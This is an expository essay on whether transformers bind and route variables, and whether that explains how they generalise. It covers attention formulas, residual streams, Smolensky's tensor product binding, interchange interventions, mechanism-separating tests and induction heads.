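# Variable binding and information routing in transformers, and whether they explain how transformers generalise

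## The claim, and the networks it compares

Variable binding means linking a variable to an arbitrary value, so that the variable later gives access to the value. Ordinary computer programs do it constantly. In the program

`a=3; b=a; print b`

the first statement binds `a` to 3, the second binds `b` to whatever `a` holds, and the third follows `b` back to 3 and prints it. Programmers call this following of a variable to its value, through other variables if necessary, dereferencing. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, has no built-in instruction for either operation. It takes in text and puts out a probability for each possible next piece of text. Many researchers nevertheless think that transformers learn to bind and dereference, and that this goes a long way towards explaining how they cope with inputs they never met in training.

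A network that completes the program with 3 could have done so in several ways. It could have executed the program by linking `b` to `a` and `a` to 3, then following the links. It could have memorised the answer because this exact string occurred in training. Or it could have guessed the number on the first line because most similar training programs printed that number. All three methods give 3 here, but they give different results on other programs. If the 3 is changed to an 8 and training never contained the new string, memorisation supplies no answer. If a statement is added, as in `a=3; c=5; b=c; print b`, the first-line rule still gives 3, but the correct answer is 5.

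A transformer could learn the guessing rule. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 17-line programs of this type. For a long stretch of training, it relied on the numbers in the first two lines, which was enough for 56% accuracy. A memory-like learner is a system that works from stored examples or associations, matching them exactly or by similarity. It is the main alternative to the view that a transformer runs programs.

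### Five premises

By the end of training, Wu and colleagues conclude, their model had stopped relying on the early lines alone. It used its internal vectors as an addressable memory and moved values from place to place within it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had earlier described small two-layer transformers as closer to a computer program running an algorithm than to a look-up table. It is a long way from findings like these to the conclusion that transformers generalise better than other networks *because* they bind variables. The argument needs five premises:

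1. Attention, the component that gives transformers their character, can bind values to variables and route them, that is, move them along paths that depend on the content of the input.
2. Trained transformers actually bind and route, including large ones trained on ordinary text.
3. Gradient descent, the training procedure, tends to find such mechanisms and not just stored answers or shortcuts.
4. The networks on the other side of the comparison (lookup tables, fully connected networks, convolutional networks) lack them.
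5. This difference explains why transformers generalise better.

Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Some other part of the transformer might do the binding. A mechanism that training reliably produces on toy programs might matter little in a large language model, which has been trained on so much text that it answers most questions from stored associations. Or the large model might have the mechanism, but more because of unusually helpful data than because of any general tendency of gradient descent.

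The premise about the other networks is weaker than it looks. *MLPs Learn In-Context* (2024) reports that networks without attention matched transformers at learning a task from examples in the input when given equal compute, and beat them on some tests of relational reasoning. Even if transformers do bind variables and the other networks do not, transformers' advantage could have another cause, such as being easier to train on a lot of data. The last premise also assumes that transformers have an advantage, and whether they do depends on the kind of generalisation.

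### Inside a transformer

A transformer first cuts its input into tokens. For the program above these could be the single characters plus the word `print`, ten tokens in all if spaces do not count. Each becomes a vector, a list of numbers:

$$x_i = e(t_i) + p_i$$

Here $e(t_i)$ is a learned vector for the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ is a vector that marks the position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the architecture, used vectors of 512 numbers. At this stage the vector for the final `b` contains no information about the 3, and the network has to add that information to the vector to print the right answer.

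Attention heads do the moving. A head computes three vectors from each token vector, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with learned matrices: $q_i = W_Q x_i$, $k_j = W_K x_j$, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The output at position $i$ is then

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how well the query at the reading position matches the key at position $j$. The fraction on the right, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 4, 0 and 0, the weights come to about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head copies almost everything from one place. In language models each position can read only from itself and from earlier positions, so information travels from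 left to right.

The matrices stay fixed once training ends, but the weights $A_{ij}$ do not. They depend on the input, so that on a different program the same head reads from a different position. This is what makes routing possible. Elhage and colleagues point out something else in the formula: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head reads, $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies, and the two are separable. A head could in principle find a position by the variable name recorded there and carry off whatever value is recorded with it, be it 3 or 8. (In the raw text the name and the value sit at different positions, so in practice this takes several heads working in sequence.)

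After the attention heads comes an MLP layer, which transforms each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) = W_2 \max(0,\; W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

Without its attention heads, a transformer would apply the same matrices at every position and pass no information between positions. It could predict the next token only from the current token and its position in the text, which isn't enough to predict the final `b`.

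A fully connected network stacks layers with this same formula, but it usually receives the whole input at once, as one long vector made by joining the token vectors end to end, so it has access to the 3 and the `b` together. However, it has separate weights for each position in the input, so what it learns about an `a` in the first position does not automatically carry over to an `a` in the fifth.

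Heads and MLP layers do not overwrite the token vectors. They add to them. After $L$ layers the vector at position $i$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have written there:

$$x_i^{(L)} = x_i^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{attn}_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{mlp}_i^{(\ell)} \right)$$

Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that different layers can write to different parts of it, and what one layer writes stays available until another removes it. Hence the comparison with memory. (The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues applied one after every addition, while many later models, including the one Wu and colleagues trained, normalise the input to each layer.)

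### Convolutions and ResNets

Convolutional networks, long the standard choice for images, also combine information from different positions, but by a fixed pattern. In one dimension a convolution is a weighted sum over fixed offsets:

$$y_i = \sum_{r=-R}^{R} W_r\, x_{i+r}$$

For images, the offsets run over a small square instead of a line. The learned matrix $W_r$ depends only on the offset $r$. In `a=3; b=a; print b`, the 3 is seven tokens before the final `b`. Inserting `c=5;` between them increases the distance to eleven. An attention head that matches on names can, in principle, work the same way after this change, whereas a convolution needs separate weights for offsets seven and eleven, and later layers then have to determine which offset applies.

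A single convolutional layer also cannot connect every pair of positions if its kernel is narrower than the input, as Vaswani and colleagues note. With a kernel of width $k$ and an input of length $n$, connecting every pair takes on the order of $n/k$ layers, or $\log_k n$ if the kernels skip positions, whereas attention needs one layer. These are reasons to expect binding to be difficult for convolutional networks, but they do not prove it impossible, because a deep stack of convolutions with nonlinear steps between them can compute many things that depend on content.

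The convolutional networks that matter most for the comparison are ResNets, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A ResNet block computes

$$y = x + F(x)$$

with $F$ usually two or three convolutional layers. The $x$ that skips past $F$ is the residual connection. He and colleagues added it because very deep networks trained badly without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of a plain network from 27.94% to 28.54%. With residual connections the same step lowered it from 27.88% to 25.03%.

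Vaswani and colleagues adopted the idea and put a residual connection around every attention and MLP layer. A transformer is therefore a residual network, with the residual stream as $x$ and an attention or MLP layer as $F$, so the residual connection cannot be what distinguishes transformers from ResNets. Elhage and colleagues call ResNets the most similar architecture in widespread use, though they note that ResNets apply a nonlinear function to the stream itself and transformers do not. The obvious place to look for the distinguishing difference is inside $F$, where a transformer mixes positions according to their content and a ResNet mixes them according to their distance.

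### Training, and what a good fit leaves open

All these networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For a language model it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the 3 a probability of 0.1 incurs a loss of 2.3 on it, and one that gives it 0.9 incurs about 0.1. Training starts from random weights $w$ and repeats

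$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w)$$

which shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss $L$ fastest, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples. Vaswani and colleagues trained their base model for 100,000 steps.

$L$ does not measure how the network reaches its answers. Executing, memorising and guessing have the same loss if they all give the right output on the training programs with equal confidence. Which method the network learns then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

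Gradient descent also does not always find a good solution when one exists. The plain 34-layer network of He and colleagues could have matched their 18-layer one exactly by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution, and the deeper network had a higher error even on the training images. So a proof that some setting of the weights makes a transformer bind variables supports the first premise but does not settle the third.

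People sometimes appeal to universal approximation here. The classical theorem is that for any continuous function $f$ on a bounded, closed set of inputs, and any tolerance $\epsilon > 0$, there is a network $g$ with one sufficiently wide hidden layer such that $|f(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon$ for every $x$ in the set. *Transformers Are Universally Consistent* (2025) lists similar theorems for convolutional networks and for transformers. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved the transformer result, which needs the position vectors, in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019). *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that ResNets are also universal approximators, even with a single neuron per hidden layer, if they are deep enough.

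Every type of network in the comparison has this property, so it cannot explain a difference between them. It also has no bearing on whether a network generalises. The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for any target function, including one that matches a program interpreter on every training program and returns nonsense on all others.

Networks do learn functions of roughly that sort when the data allow nothing else. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training standard image networks on real images with randomly assigned labels. The networks reached zero training error but did no better than chance on test images. Convolutional networks also fit the training data perfectly when random pixels replaced the images. So networks that generalise well when the labels are real can also memorise random ones. *Memorization in image classification*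 (2026) adds that separately trained networks which have memorised the same random labels agree on the training images but still differ substantially on unseen ones, so a perfect fit determines very little about what a network does on other images.

### Swapping activations

Different methods can produce the same outputs, so much of the evidence about binding comes from changing a network's internal activations and seeing how the output changes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives the example of a small network with two hidden values that computes a true-or-false function. On the input [0, 1], the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, which counts as false because it is below zero. Changing the first hidden value to 1.34 while keeping the same input raises the output to 0.48, which counts as true.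 This shows that the first hidden value is a cause of the answer and not merely correlated with it.

In an interchange intervention, the new value comes from a run of the same network on another input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls the two inputs the base and the source. For example, the base could be `a=3; b=a; print b` and the source `a=8; b=a; print b`. The experimenter runs the source and saves the residual stream vector at the second `a`, say after layer 5, then runs the base, puts the saved vector in the same place, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the output changes from 3 to 8, that vector was carrying the value towards the answer. If it stays at 3, the value had not yet arrived there, had already moved on, or takes another path. Repeating this for every layer and position maps the route, and Wu and colleagues traced their model this way.

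A network may spread one variable over many neurons, in which case swapping single neurons reveals little about the variable. Researchers then convert the activations to new coordinates, make the swap there, and convert back. Either way, a successful swap establishes that a vector carries the value, but showing that the network uses it as the value *of a particular variable* takes further tests.

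### Kinds of generalisation

Wu and colleagues report over 99.9% accuracy on 49,000 programs that their model had not trained on, which makes rote storage of whole programs a poor explanation. But the same random procedure generated these programs and the 450,000 training programs, using the same 26 letters and ten digits, length of 17 lines, and chains of one to four steps. Like most machine learning benchmarks, the score therefore measures performance on new samples of the training kind. A memory-like learner can do well on such samples if the training examples lie close enough together. Three harder tests bear more directly on binding.

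One test uses unseen symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, write tasks as templates such as `α=1; β=-1; print(α)`, where the Greek letters stand for any variable names. The network is trained with one set of names and tested with names that never occurred in training. When the answer is a number, they prove that an idealised one-layer transformer passes, given enough sufficiently varied data, and that fully connected networks fail however much data they get. When the answer must itself be a symbol absent from training, they prove that transformers with large token vectors fail even to copy it from the input, so a network that generalises to unseen symbols in its input may still be unable to output them.

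Recombination means combining familiar symbols in new ways. *Assign and Add* (2026) trains a small transformer on sequences like `c=1,b=17,a=42,b+19=?`, with addition modulo 59, so the model has to look up `b` and then add 17 and 19 to get 36. The training additions omit some pairs of numbers, and certain variables never appear in certain positions in the sum. A network that looks up values by name and applies a general rule for addition should handle these missing cases, but one that has stored the sums it saw in training has no stored answer for them.

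The remaining test is longer inputs, where a network can fail for reasons that have little to do with binding. If a transformer learns a separate vector for each position, the positions beyond its longest training input have untrained vectors. Vaswani and colleagues chose vectors built from sine and cosine waves partly because these might let the model extrapolate to longer inputs, though they did not claim to have shown this. A transformer may also have too few layers for longer chains of variables. If each step from one variable to the next takes at least one layer, a transformer that handles chains of four perfectly may fail on a chain of twenty.

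## What counts as variable binding

A computer binds variables using addressable memory, a long row of cells in which each cell's number is its address. To run `a=3`, the computer reserves a cell for `a`, say cell 100, and writes a 3 into it. To run `b=a`, it reads cell 100 and copies the value into the cell for `b`, say cell 101. To run `print b`, it reads cell 101. The processor follows the same steps whatever number the cells contain, even one that no program has used before. Wu and colleagues stress that the procedure doesn't depend on the values, because this lets one procedure handle inputs that would otherwise each need their own.

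The computer could also run `b=a` by writing the address 100 into cell 101. Cell 101 would then contain a pointer, and `print b` would follow it to cell 100 to find the 3. The two methods give the same output until the program changes `a`. For `a=3; b=a; a=8; print b`, copying the value gives 3 and using the pointer gives 8. In most programming languages, the right answer is 3.

Separate cells also keep values apart, so writing to one doesn't change the others. A neural network has no ready-made cells, and Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, recount an argument by Gallistel and King that it cannot have anything equivalent. They argue that what one part of a network represents usually depends on many other parts, so a change in one place has effects everywhere and no component can serve purely as memory. Buder-Gröndahl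 and colleagues do not find this argument conclusive, because training might produce this separation without anyone designing it.

### Systematicity, and rules for any value

The dispute is older than transformers. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed to explain the mind with neural networks instead of programs that operate on symbols. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this approach could not work as a theory of thinking.

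Their main evidence was what they called systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might not, because they could learn any entry without learning the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the difference to speakers building both sentences, and both thoughts, out of the same parts. In the networks they had in mind, nodes only excite or inhibit one another. To get from "A and B" to "A", such a network needs a node for "A and B" connected to the node for "A", and it needs another such connection for every other conjunction. A symbolic machine needs only one rule, which derives P from any expression of the form P&Q. P and Q are variables in that rule, so the argument about systematicity is also an argument about binding.

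A feature for each person in each role is not always enough to represent who loves whom. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally would have the features John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates and Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary would have exactly the same features. More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would tell the two apart, but then the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. (They cite an estimate that English has as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.) Even these features would not distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

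Critics of connectionism accept that a network can bind variables if someone wires it up to implement a symbolic machine. *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) therefore presents a dilemma. Connectionist models either only associate unstructured items, and so cannot explain much of cognition, or they process structured ones, and so merely describe the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. The second possibility doesn't count against variable binding in transformers, because a network that implements variable binding does bind variables, whatever that implies for theories of the mind.

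Fodor and Pylyshyn also require that the structure cause the system's behaviour, and this condition does carry over to transformers. A network doesn't meet it if an observer can describe its state as having a variable part and a value part but what the network does next doesn't depend on those parts. Interchange interventions matter so much to the question because they test for this dependence.

In work from 1998 and 2001, Gary Marcus emphasised rules. As Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues describe his view, binding requires a system to link variables to particular instances and also to perform operations on the variables themselves. They contrast the rule "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" with the rule "map any input to itself". If *a* and *b* are the only inputs, nobody can tell from the outputs which rule a system follows.

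Marcus's standard illustration is copying binary numbers. Suppose a fully connected network trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and then has to copy 0111. A person copies the final 1 easily, but the network has a separate output unit for the last digit, and training never pushed that unit towards a 1. The other units have learned to copy 1s, but that does not help the last one.

Connectionists had several answers. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, disputed that connectionism does without structured representations. They pointed to numerous attempts to build such representations into networks, and concluded that structured representations could not be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky (1990) made the most fully worked-out attempt in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, which began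 as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He wanted patterns of activity that represent which value belongs to which variable. He did not want networks that merely implement symbolic programs, because he expected such networks to be just as brittle as the programs.

### Binding with outer products

Smolensky describes a structure by its roles and their fillers. In `x=3; y=7` the roles are x and y and the fillers are 3 and 7. Give each one a vector:

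$$r_x = (1,0), \quad r_y = (0,1), \quad f_3 = (1,0), \quad f_7 = (0,1)$$

If a network represents the whole program by adding up the vectors for its variables and values, it records which ones occurred but loses the pairing between them. For `x=3; y=7` the total is (1,0) + (1,0) + (0,1) + (0,1) = (2,2). The same four vectors are added for `x=7; y=3`, so the total is again (2,2). Keeping roles and fillers in separate sets of units doesn't help, because the roles then add up to (1,1) and the fillers to (1,1) in both cases. This is the binding problem in its simplest form, and it is the same problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised with their example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally.

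Smolensky's remedy is to multiply each filler by its role before adding. The outer product $f r^\top$ is a matrix with one entry for every pair of a filler component and a role component. For `x=3; y=7` the sum of the two products is

$$f_3 r_x^\top + f_7 r_y^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and for `x=7; y=3` it is

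$$f_7 r_x^\top + f_3 r_y^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ, so the pairing survives. To look up x, multiply the matrix by $r_x$. The first matrix gives (1,0), which is 3, and the second gives (0,1), which is 7. (Attention performs a closely related retrieval by role.)

The retrieval is this clean because $r_x$ and $r_y$ are at right angles. Now change $r_y$ to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length 1 but overlaps with $r_x$. The matrix for `x=3; y=7` becomes

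$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and looking up x gives $B r_x = (1, 0.6)$. That is a full-strength 3 with 0.6 of a 7 mixed in. Looking up y gives (0.6, 1), a 7 with 0.6 of a 3. In general, retrieving role $i$ gives

$$B r_i = \sum_j f_j\,(r_j \cdot r_i)$$

so every other filler intrudes in proportion to the overlap between its role and the one that the network is looking up.

With two variables, the right answer still has the larger component. But if a third variable z has the role (0.6, −0.8) and also holds 7, looking up x gives (1, 1.2), because the unwanted contributions from the two 7s add up. The network would then output 7, while the correct output of the program is 3.

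Smolensky proves that exact retrieval is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The network multiplies by a corrected vector instead of $r_x$, one that has a dot product of 1 with $r_x$ and 0 with every other role. For $r_x = (1,0)$ and $r_y = (0.6, 0.8)$, the corrected vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying by it returns exactly (1, 0). No such vector exists for x, y and z together, because three vectors in two dimensions cannot be independent. Exact retrieval for twenty variables therefore requires role vectors with at least twenty components. The network also needs one unit for each pairing of a role component with a filler component, so 512 units, the width of one residual stream vector in Wu and colleagues' model, would suffice for roles of 16 components and fillers of 32.

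Multiplying helps only if the roles are well chosen. Smolensky gives the example of storing two strings, *ab* and *cd*, with the roles "first letter" and "second letter". The sum contains a and c as first letters and b and d as second letters, so it is identical to the sum for *ad* and *cb*. The same problem arises in a program if the roles are "left of the equals sign" and "right of the equals sign", because `x=3; y=7` and `x=7; y=3` are again represented identically. To tell them apart, the role of each value has to be the variable it is assigned to.

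The construction refutes the general claim that vectors of activity cannot keep bindings apart. But Smolensky specified these representations by hand, so it leaves open whether training would produce them and whether a network that had them would use them.

### Five mechanisms and the tests that separate them

At least five mechanisms could make a network print 3 for `a=3; b=a; print b`, and only the last is variable binding in the full sense.

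1. A memorised answer, attached to the whole input string.
2. An association by co-occurrence. The answer depends on which symbols are present and not on how they are arranged. If 3 often appeared together with `a` and `b` in training, the network prints 3 when it meets them again.
3. A fixed positional slot. The network reads a certain place in the input, whatever the variables are called. Smolensky notes that most connectionist systems represented structured data this way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven pools of input units, one for the letter to be pronounced and one for each of the three letters on either side.
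4. A pointer that the network follows. At the query it looks for the statement that assigns `b`, finds `a` there, looks for the statement that assigns `a`, and so on until it reaches a number.
5. A variable that accepts any value. Each name gives access to whatever the program last put there, and the same operations work for every value.

The simplest test of variable binding is to swap the variables' values. The programs `x=3; y=7; print x` and `x=7; y=3; print x` contain the same symbols, so a model that ignores their order gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. A model that has memorised answers also fails if the swapped program was not in its training data. But a model that always reads the number in the first assignment passes, as does one that uses pointers or variables, so the test can't distinguish between them.

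Adding distractors reveals whether a network is just reading the value from a fixed position, because an irrelevant statement such as `c=5` can come first. Wu and colleagues' programs contain chains of irrelevant assignments, some of which branch off the chain that leads to the answer, so the network can't succeed just by ignoring variables unconnected to the query.

Chained references, as in `c=5; a=3; d=c; b=a; print b`, test whether the network follows links at all, because a single lookup of `b` returns the letter `a`. Long chains are not necessarily harder than short ones. When Wu and colleagues' model still relied on the early lines, it was more accurate on long chains, because their random procedure for generating programs tended to put a long chain's starting number near the top. Chains are informative only if the experimenter also checks programs where the number on the first line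 is not the correct answer.

When a program assigns a value that never occurred in training, the outcome depends on a different part of the mechanism. Memorised answers and associations don't cover the new value. A slot or a pointer determines where the network reads, but not which values it can copy from there. A network that has learned a separate copying step for each familiar digit (Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues' first rule) reads from the right place but still gives the wrong answer, whereas one with a general copying step answers correctly.

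Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues tried a version of this test on T5, a transformer that already had extensive training on text. They trained it further on four simple tasks using ten letters and tested it on ten others. The tasks were copying or reversing a string, judging whether one string copies or reverses another, recognising palindromes, and detecting whether any letter occurs twice. Accuracy on the new letters was between 88% and 100%. But T5 had met all twenty letters in its original training, and its vectors for them may resemble one another enough for a response learned on one letter to carry over to the next. The letters were new to the task without being new to the network. (The proofs by Boix-Adserà and colleagues concern the stricter case.)

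They then added an association to the further training data that T5 could use as a shortcut. In the palindrome task, for example, every palindrome used letters from one set and every non-palindrome used letters from another, and they swapped the sets at test time. On all the tasks that asked for a judgement, accuracy fell to 10% or less, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so T5 was classifying by the letters. Breaking the pattern in a tenth of the training examples raised accuracy on palindromes to about 90%, but accuracy on repeated letters stayed at 30% or below. So the same network can generalise to new letters, but it falls back on co-occurrence when the letters in its training data predict the answer.

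Reassignment distinguishes variable binding from simple pointer following. After `a=3; b=a; a=8`, the correct value of `b` is 3 and that of `a` is 8. A network that follows pointers back from the query goes from `b` to `a` and then finds two assignments to `a`. If it always takes the latest, it gets `b` wrong, and if it always takes the earliest, it gets `a` wrong. A transformer that reads from left to right can avoid this problem by looking up the value of `a` at the position of `b=a`, rather than waiting for the query. It can't yet see `a=8` at that position, so the only value it can find is 3.

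The table assumes that the test programs are absent from training and that there are enough of them for lucky guesses not to matter.

| Mechanism | Swapped values | Distractors | Chains | Unseen values | Reassignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answer | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Association | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Fixed slot | passes | fails | fails | passes if copying is general | fails |
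| Followed pointer | passes | passes | passes | passes if copying is general | fails |
| Variable | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Memorised answers and associations fail the same tests, but we can distinguish them on ordinary new programs, where an association will often do better than chance and a memorised answer will not. Real networks may also combine mechanisms, using a slot where it works and a pointer elsewhere, so an overall accuracy figure can obscure the fact that a network uses both.

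Passing all of these tests would still not prove that a network has learned a rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues point out that success at a task the rule describes shows this only if the network would have failed without the rule. Each test gives evidence against one particular alternative, so an associative mechanism that nobody has thought of could still explain the success.

### Memory inside or outside the network

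Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues also raise a different kind of objection, that a transformer might take part in symbolic computation without having any variables of its own. T5 coped much better with the exchanged letter sets when it had to write out a string than when it had to judge one. With no corrective examples, it copied correctly 75% of the time and reversed correctly 72% of the time. They suggest that when a transformer copies a string, the text serves as its memory and the transformer is only the processor. Attending to the first position, whatever letter is there, resembles reading from a memory address. Producing a letter resembles writing to memory, and the network can read its earlier output back. A judgement comes in one step, so the network has to hold any intermediate results internally. They leave open whether transformers also learn symbolic rules internally.

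The experiment is weak evidence for this, because the writing task differed in another way. Its input began with the word "copy" or "reverse", which gave T5 an easy, correct cue to use instead of the misleading letters. In the judgement tasks, T5 could avoid going by the letters only by working out the relation between them. T5 may have done better at writing only because the correct cue was easier to use.

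The location of the memory also can't matter very much in itself. A computer keeps most of its variables in memory chips outside the processor, and we still say that it has variables. If the two descriptions of a transformer agree on what it will do with every input and after every intervention, choosing between them only means choosing where to draw the boundary of the system.

They disagree about intermediate results. In `a=3; b=a; print b`, the text at the second `a` contains no number, so if the text is the only memory, an interchange intervention there should not change which number the network prints. Wu and colleagues' interventions showed that for most kinds of program, the number was passed along the right-hand sides of the chain. Their model also follows its chains and prints the answer in one step, without writing out intermediate results. So the text is not the only memory, at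 least in that model.

The external description may still be right about long computations. A network may be able to follow a chain too long for its layers if it can write `b=3` into its output, read it back and continue from there. An experimenter could test the same network on the same chains, with and without letting it write out the steps. If it fails even on chains of two when it has to answer at once, it is using the text as its memory. If it fails only on chains longer than its layers allow, it has internal memory but not enough for those chains.

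Counting the text as memory also weakens one of the older objections. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network has no expandable memory, because adding memory means adding units, which changes the network, whereas a Turing machine can be given more tape without changing the machine. A transformer that receives a longer text has more residual stream vectors to write to, and its weights stay the same.

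## How attention finds and forwards information

If the residual stream serves as a memory, an attention head has to find the right vector in it and then copy the right part of that vector. These two jobs are easier to see separately if we multiply out the head's matrices:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$$

An attention head uses the product $W_Q^\top W_K$ to score how strongly one position should read from another. Elhage and colleagues call the path from two tokens to this score the query-key circuit. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head forwards from a position it reads, and they call the path from the token there to the network's prediction the output-value circuit. In one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, meaning that reading a token made the model more likely to predict that same token.

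Because the circuits are separate, what a head copies from a position can't depend on which position it copies to. This causes characteristic errors. If a single head makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because it copies the same information from "keep" whether the current word is "in" or "at". The restriction helps with looking up variables, since the value copied shouldn't depend on which name was used to find it.

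Elhage and colleagues also describe running a network twice, saving all the attention weights $A_{ij}$ from the first run and forcing the second run to use them. If the network has no MLP layers and we ignore normalisation, its output on the second run is a linear function of its input tokens, so the network's only nonlinearity is in how it computes the attention weights, which determine where each position reads from.

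### Connections that depend on the input

The connection from position $j$ to position $i$ is $A_{ij} W_O W_V$, a fixed matrix multiplied by a number that changes with the input. In a convolution, the connection is $W_{j-i}$, which doesn't change with the input. Suppose the network has to find the number that followed the last token when it appeared earlier, in `x 7 y 3 x` and in `y 7 x 3 x`. The answer is three places back in the first sequence and one place back in the second. An attention head can put almost all of its weight on the 7 in the first sequence and on the 3 in the second. A convolution that covers both offsets brings in both numbers each time.

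Elhage and colleagues show that attention can also reproduce any convolution exactly, using a set of heads that each always read at one of the convolution's offsets. A few heads in their one-layer models nearly did this, such as one that read mainly from the current or previous token.

In 2020, participants in an online forum debated whether input-dependent weights make transformers a different kind of network. One argued that an ordinary deep network only multiplies its activations by matrices that stay fixed after training, whereas a transformer computes a new matrix of attention weights from every input, and so learns from its input while processing it. Their opponent replied that this argument confuses two meanings of "weights", the numbers that gradient descent adjusts and the numbers that multiply activations. Adjusting the first kind is learning, but a network isn't necessarily learning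 just because the second kind depends on the input. The opponent agreed that multiplying one function of the input by another widens the range of calculations a network can do.

The opponent seems right about learning, and fully connected layers also have input-dependent connections. In the layer $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x)$, the input determines which hidden units are above zero, so the layer acts on $x$ as the matrix $W_2 D(x) W_1$, where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that depends on $x$. Attention, by contrast, computes the strength of a connection by comparing the contents of two positions, and it uses the same learned matrices for every pair. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position, so for an input of 100 tokens it would have to learn the comparison separately for each of 4,950 pairs.

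### An induction head on five tokens

In the sequence `x 7 y 3 x`, 7 follows the first `x`, so a network that treats the sequence as a list of names and values should predict 7 next. An induction head makes this prediction by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it.

One layer of attention is not enough because the vector at the 7 starts out containing only the token 7 and its position, not the `x` before it. If the last position attended to other vectors containing `x`, it would copy the first `x` instead of the 7.

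A head in the first layer solves this by always reading from the previous position and copying the token there into an unused part of the current vector. Elhage and colleagues' models start every sequence with a special start token, so the residual stream after the first layer contains:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | `x` | 7 | `y` | 3 | `x` |
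| Copied from the previous position | start | start | `x` | 7 | `y` | 3 |

(Position 0 has nothing before it and can only read from itself.)

The induction head is in the second layer. It computes queries from the upper row and keys from the lower one. The query at position 5 is therefore `x`, and the only matching key is at position 2. The head's value matrix reads from the upper row, so it copies the 7 from position 2 to position 5, where the network turns it into a prediction. If $e(t)$ is the vector for token $t$, the part of the score that does the matching is

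$$e(t_i)^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}}\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where the matrices marked "prev" belong to the head in the first layer. The score compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$, and it has to be high when they are the same.

The same weights handle other sequences. For `x 7 y 3 y` the query is `y`, which matches position 4, so the head copies the 3. Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still read from the right places. Knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens, so this is good evidence that the heads match tokens by identity. The tokens came from the model's own vocabulary and already had trained vectors, so this wasn't strictly a test of unseen symbols. When there is no earlier match, the heads read from the start token and copy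 almost nothing.

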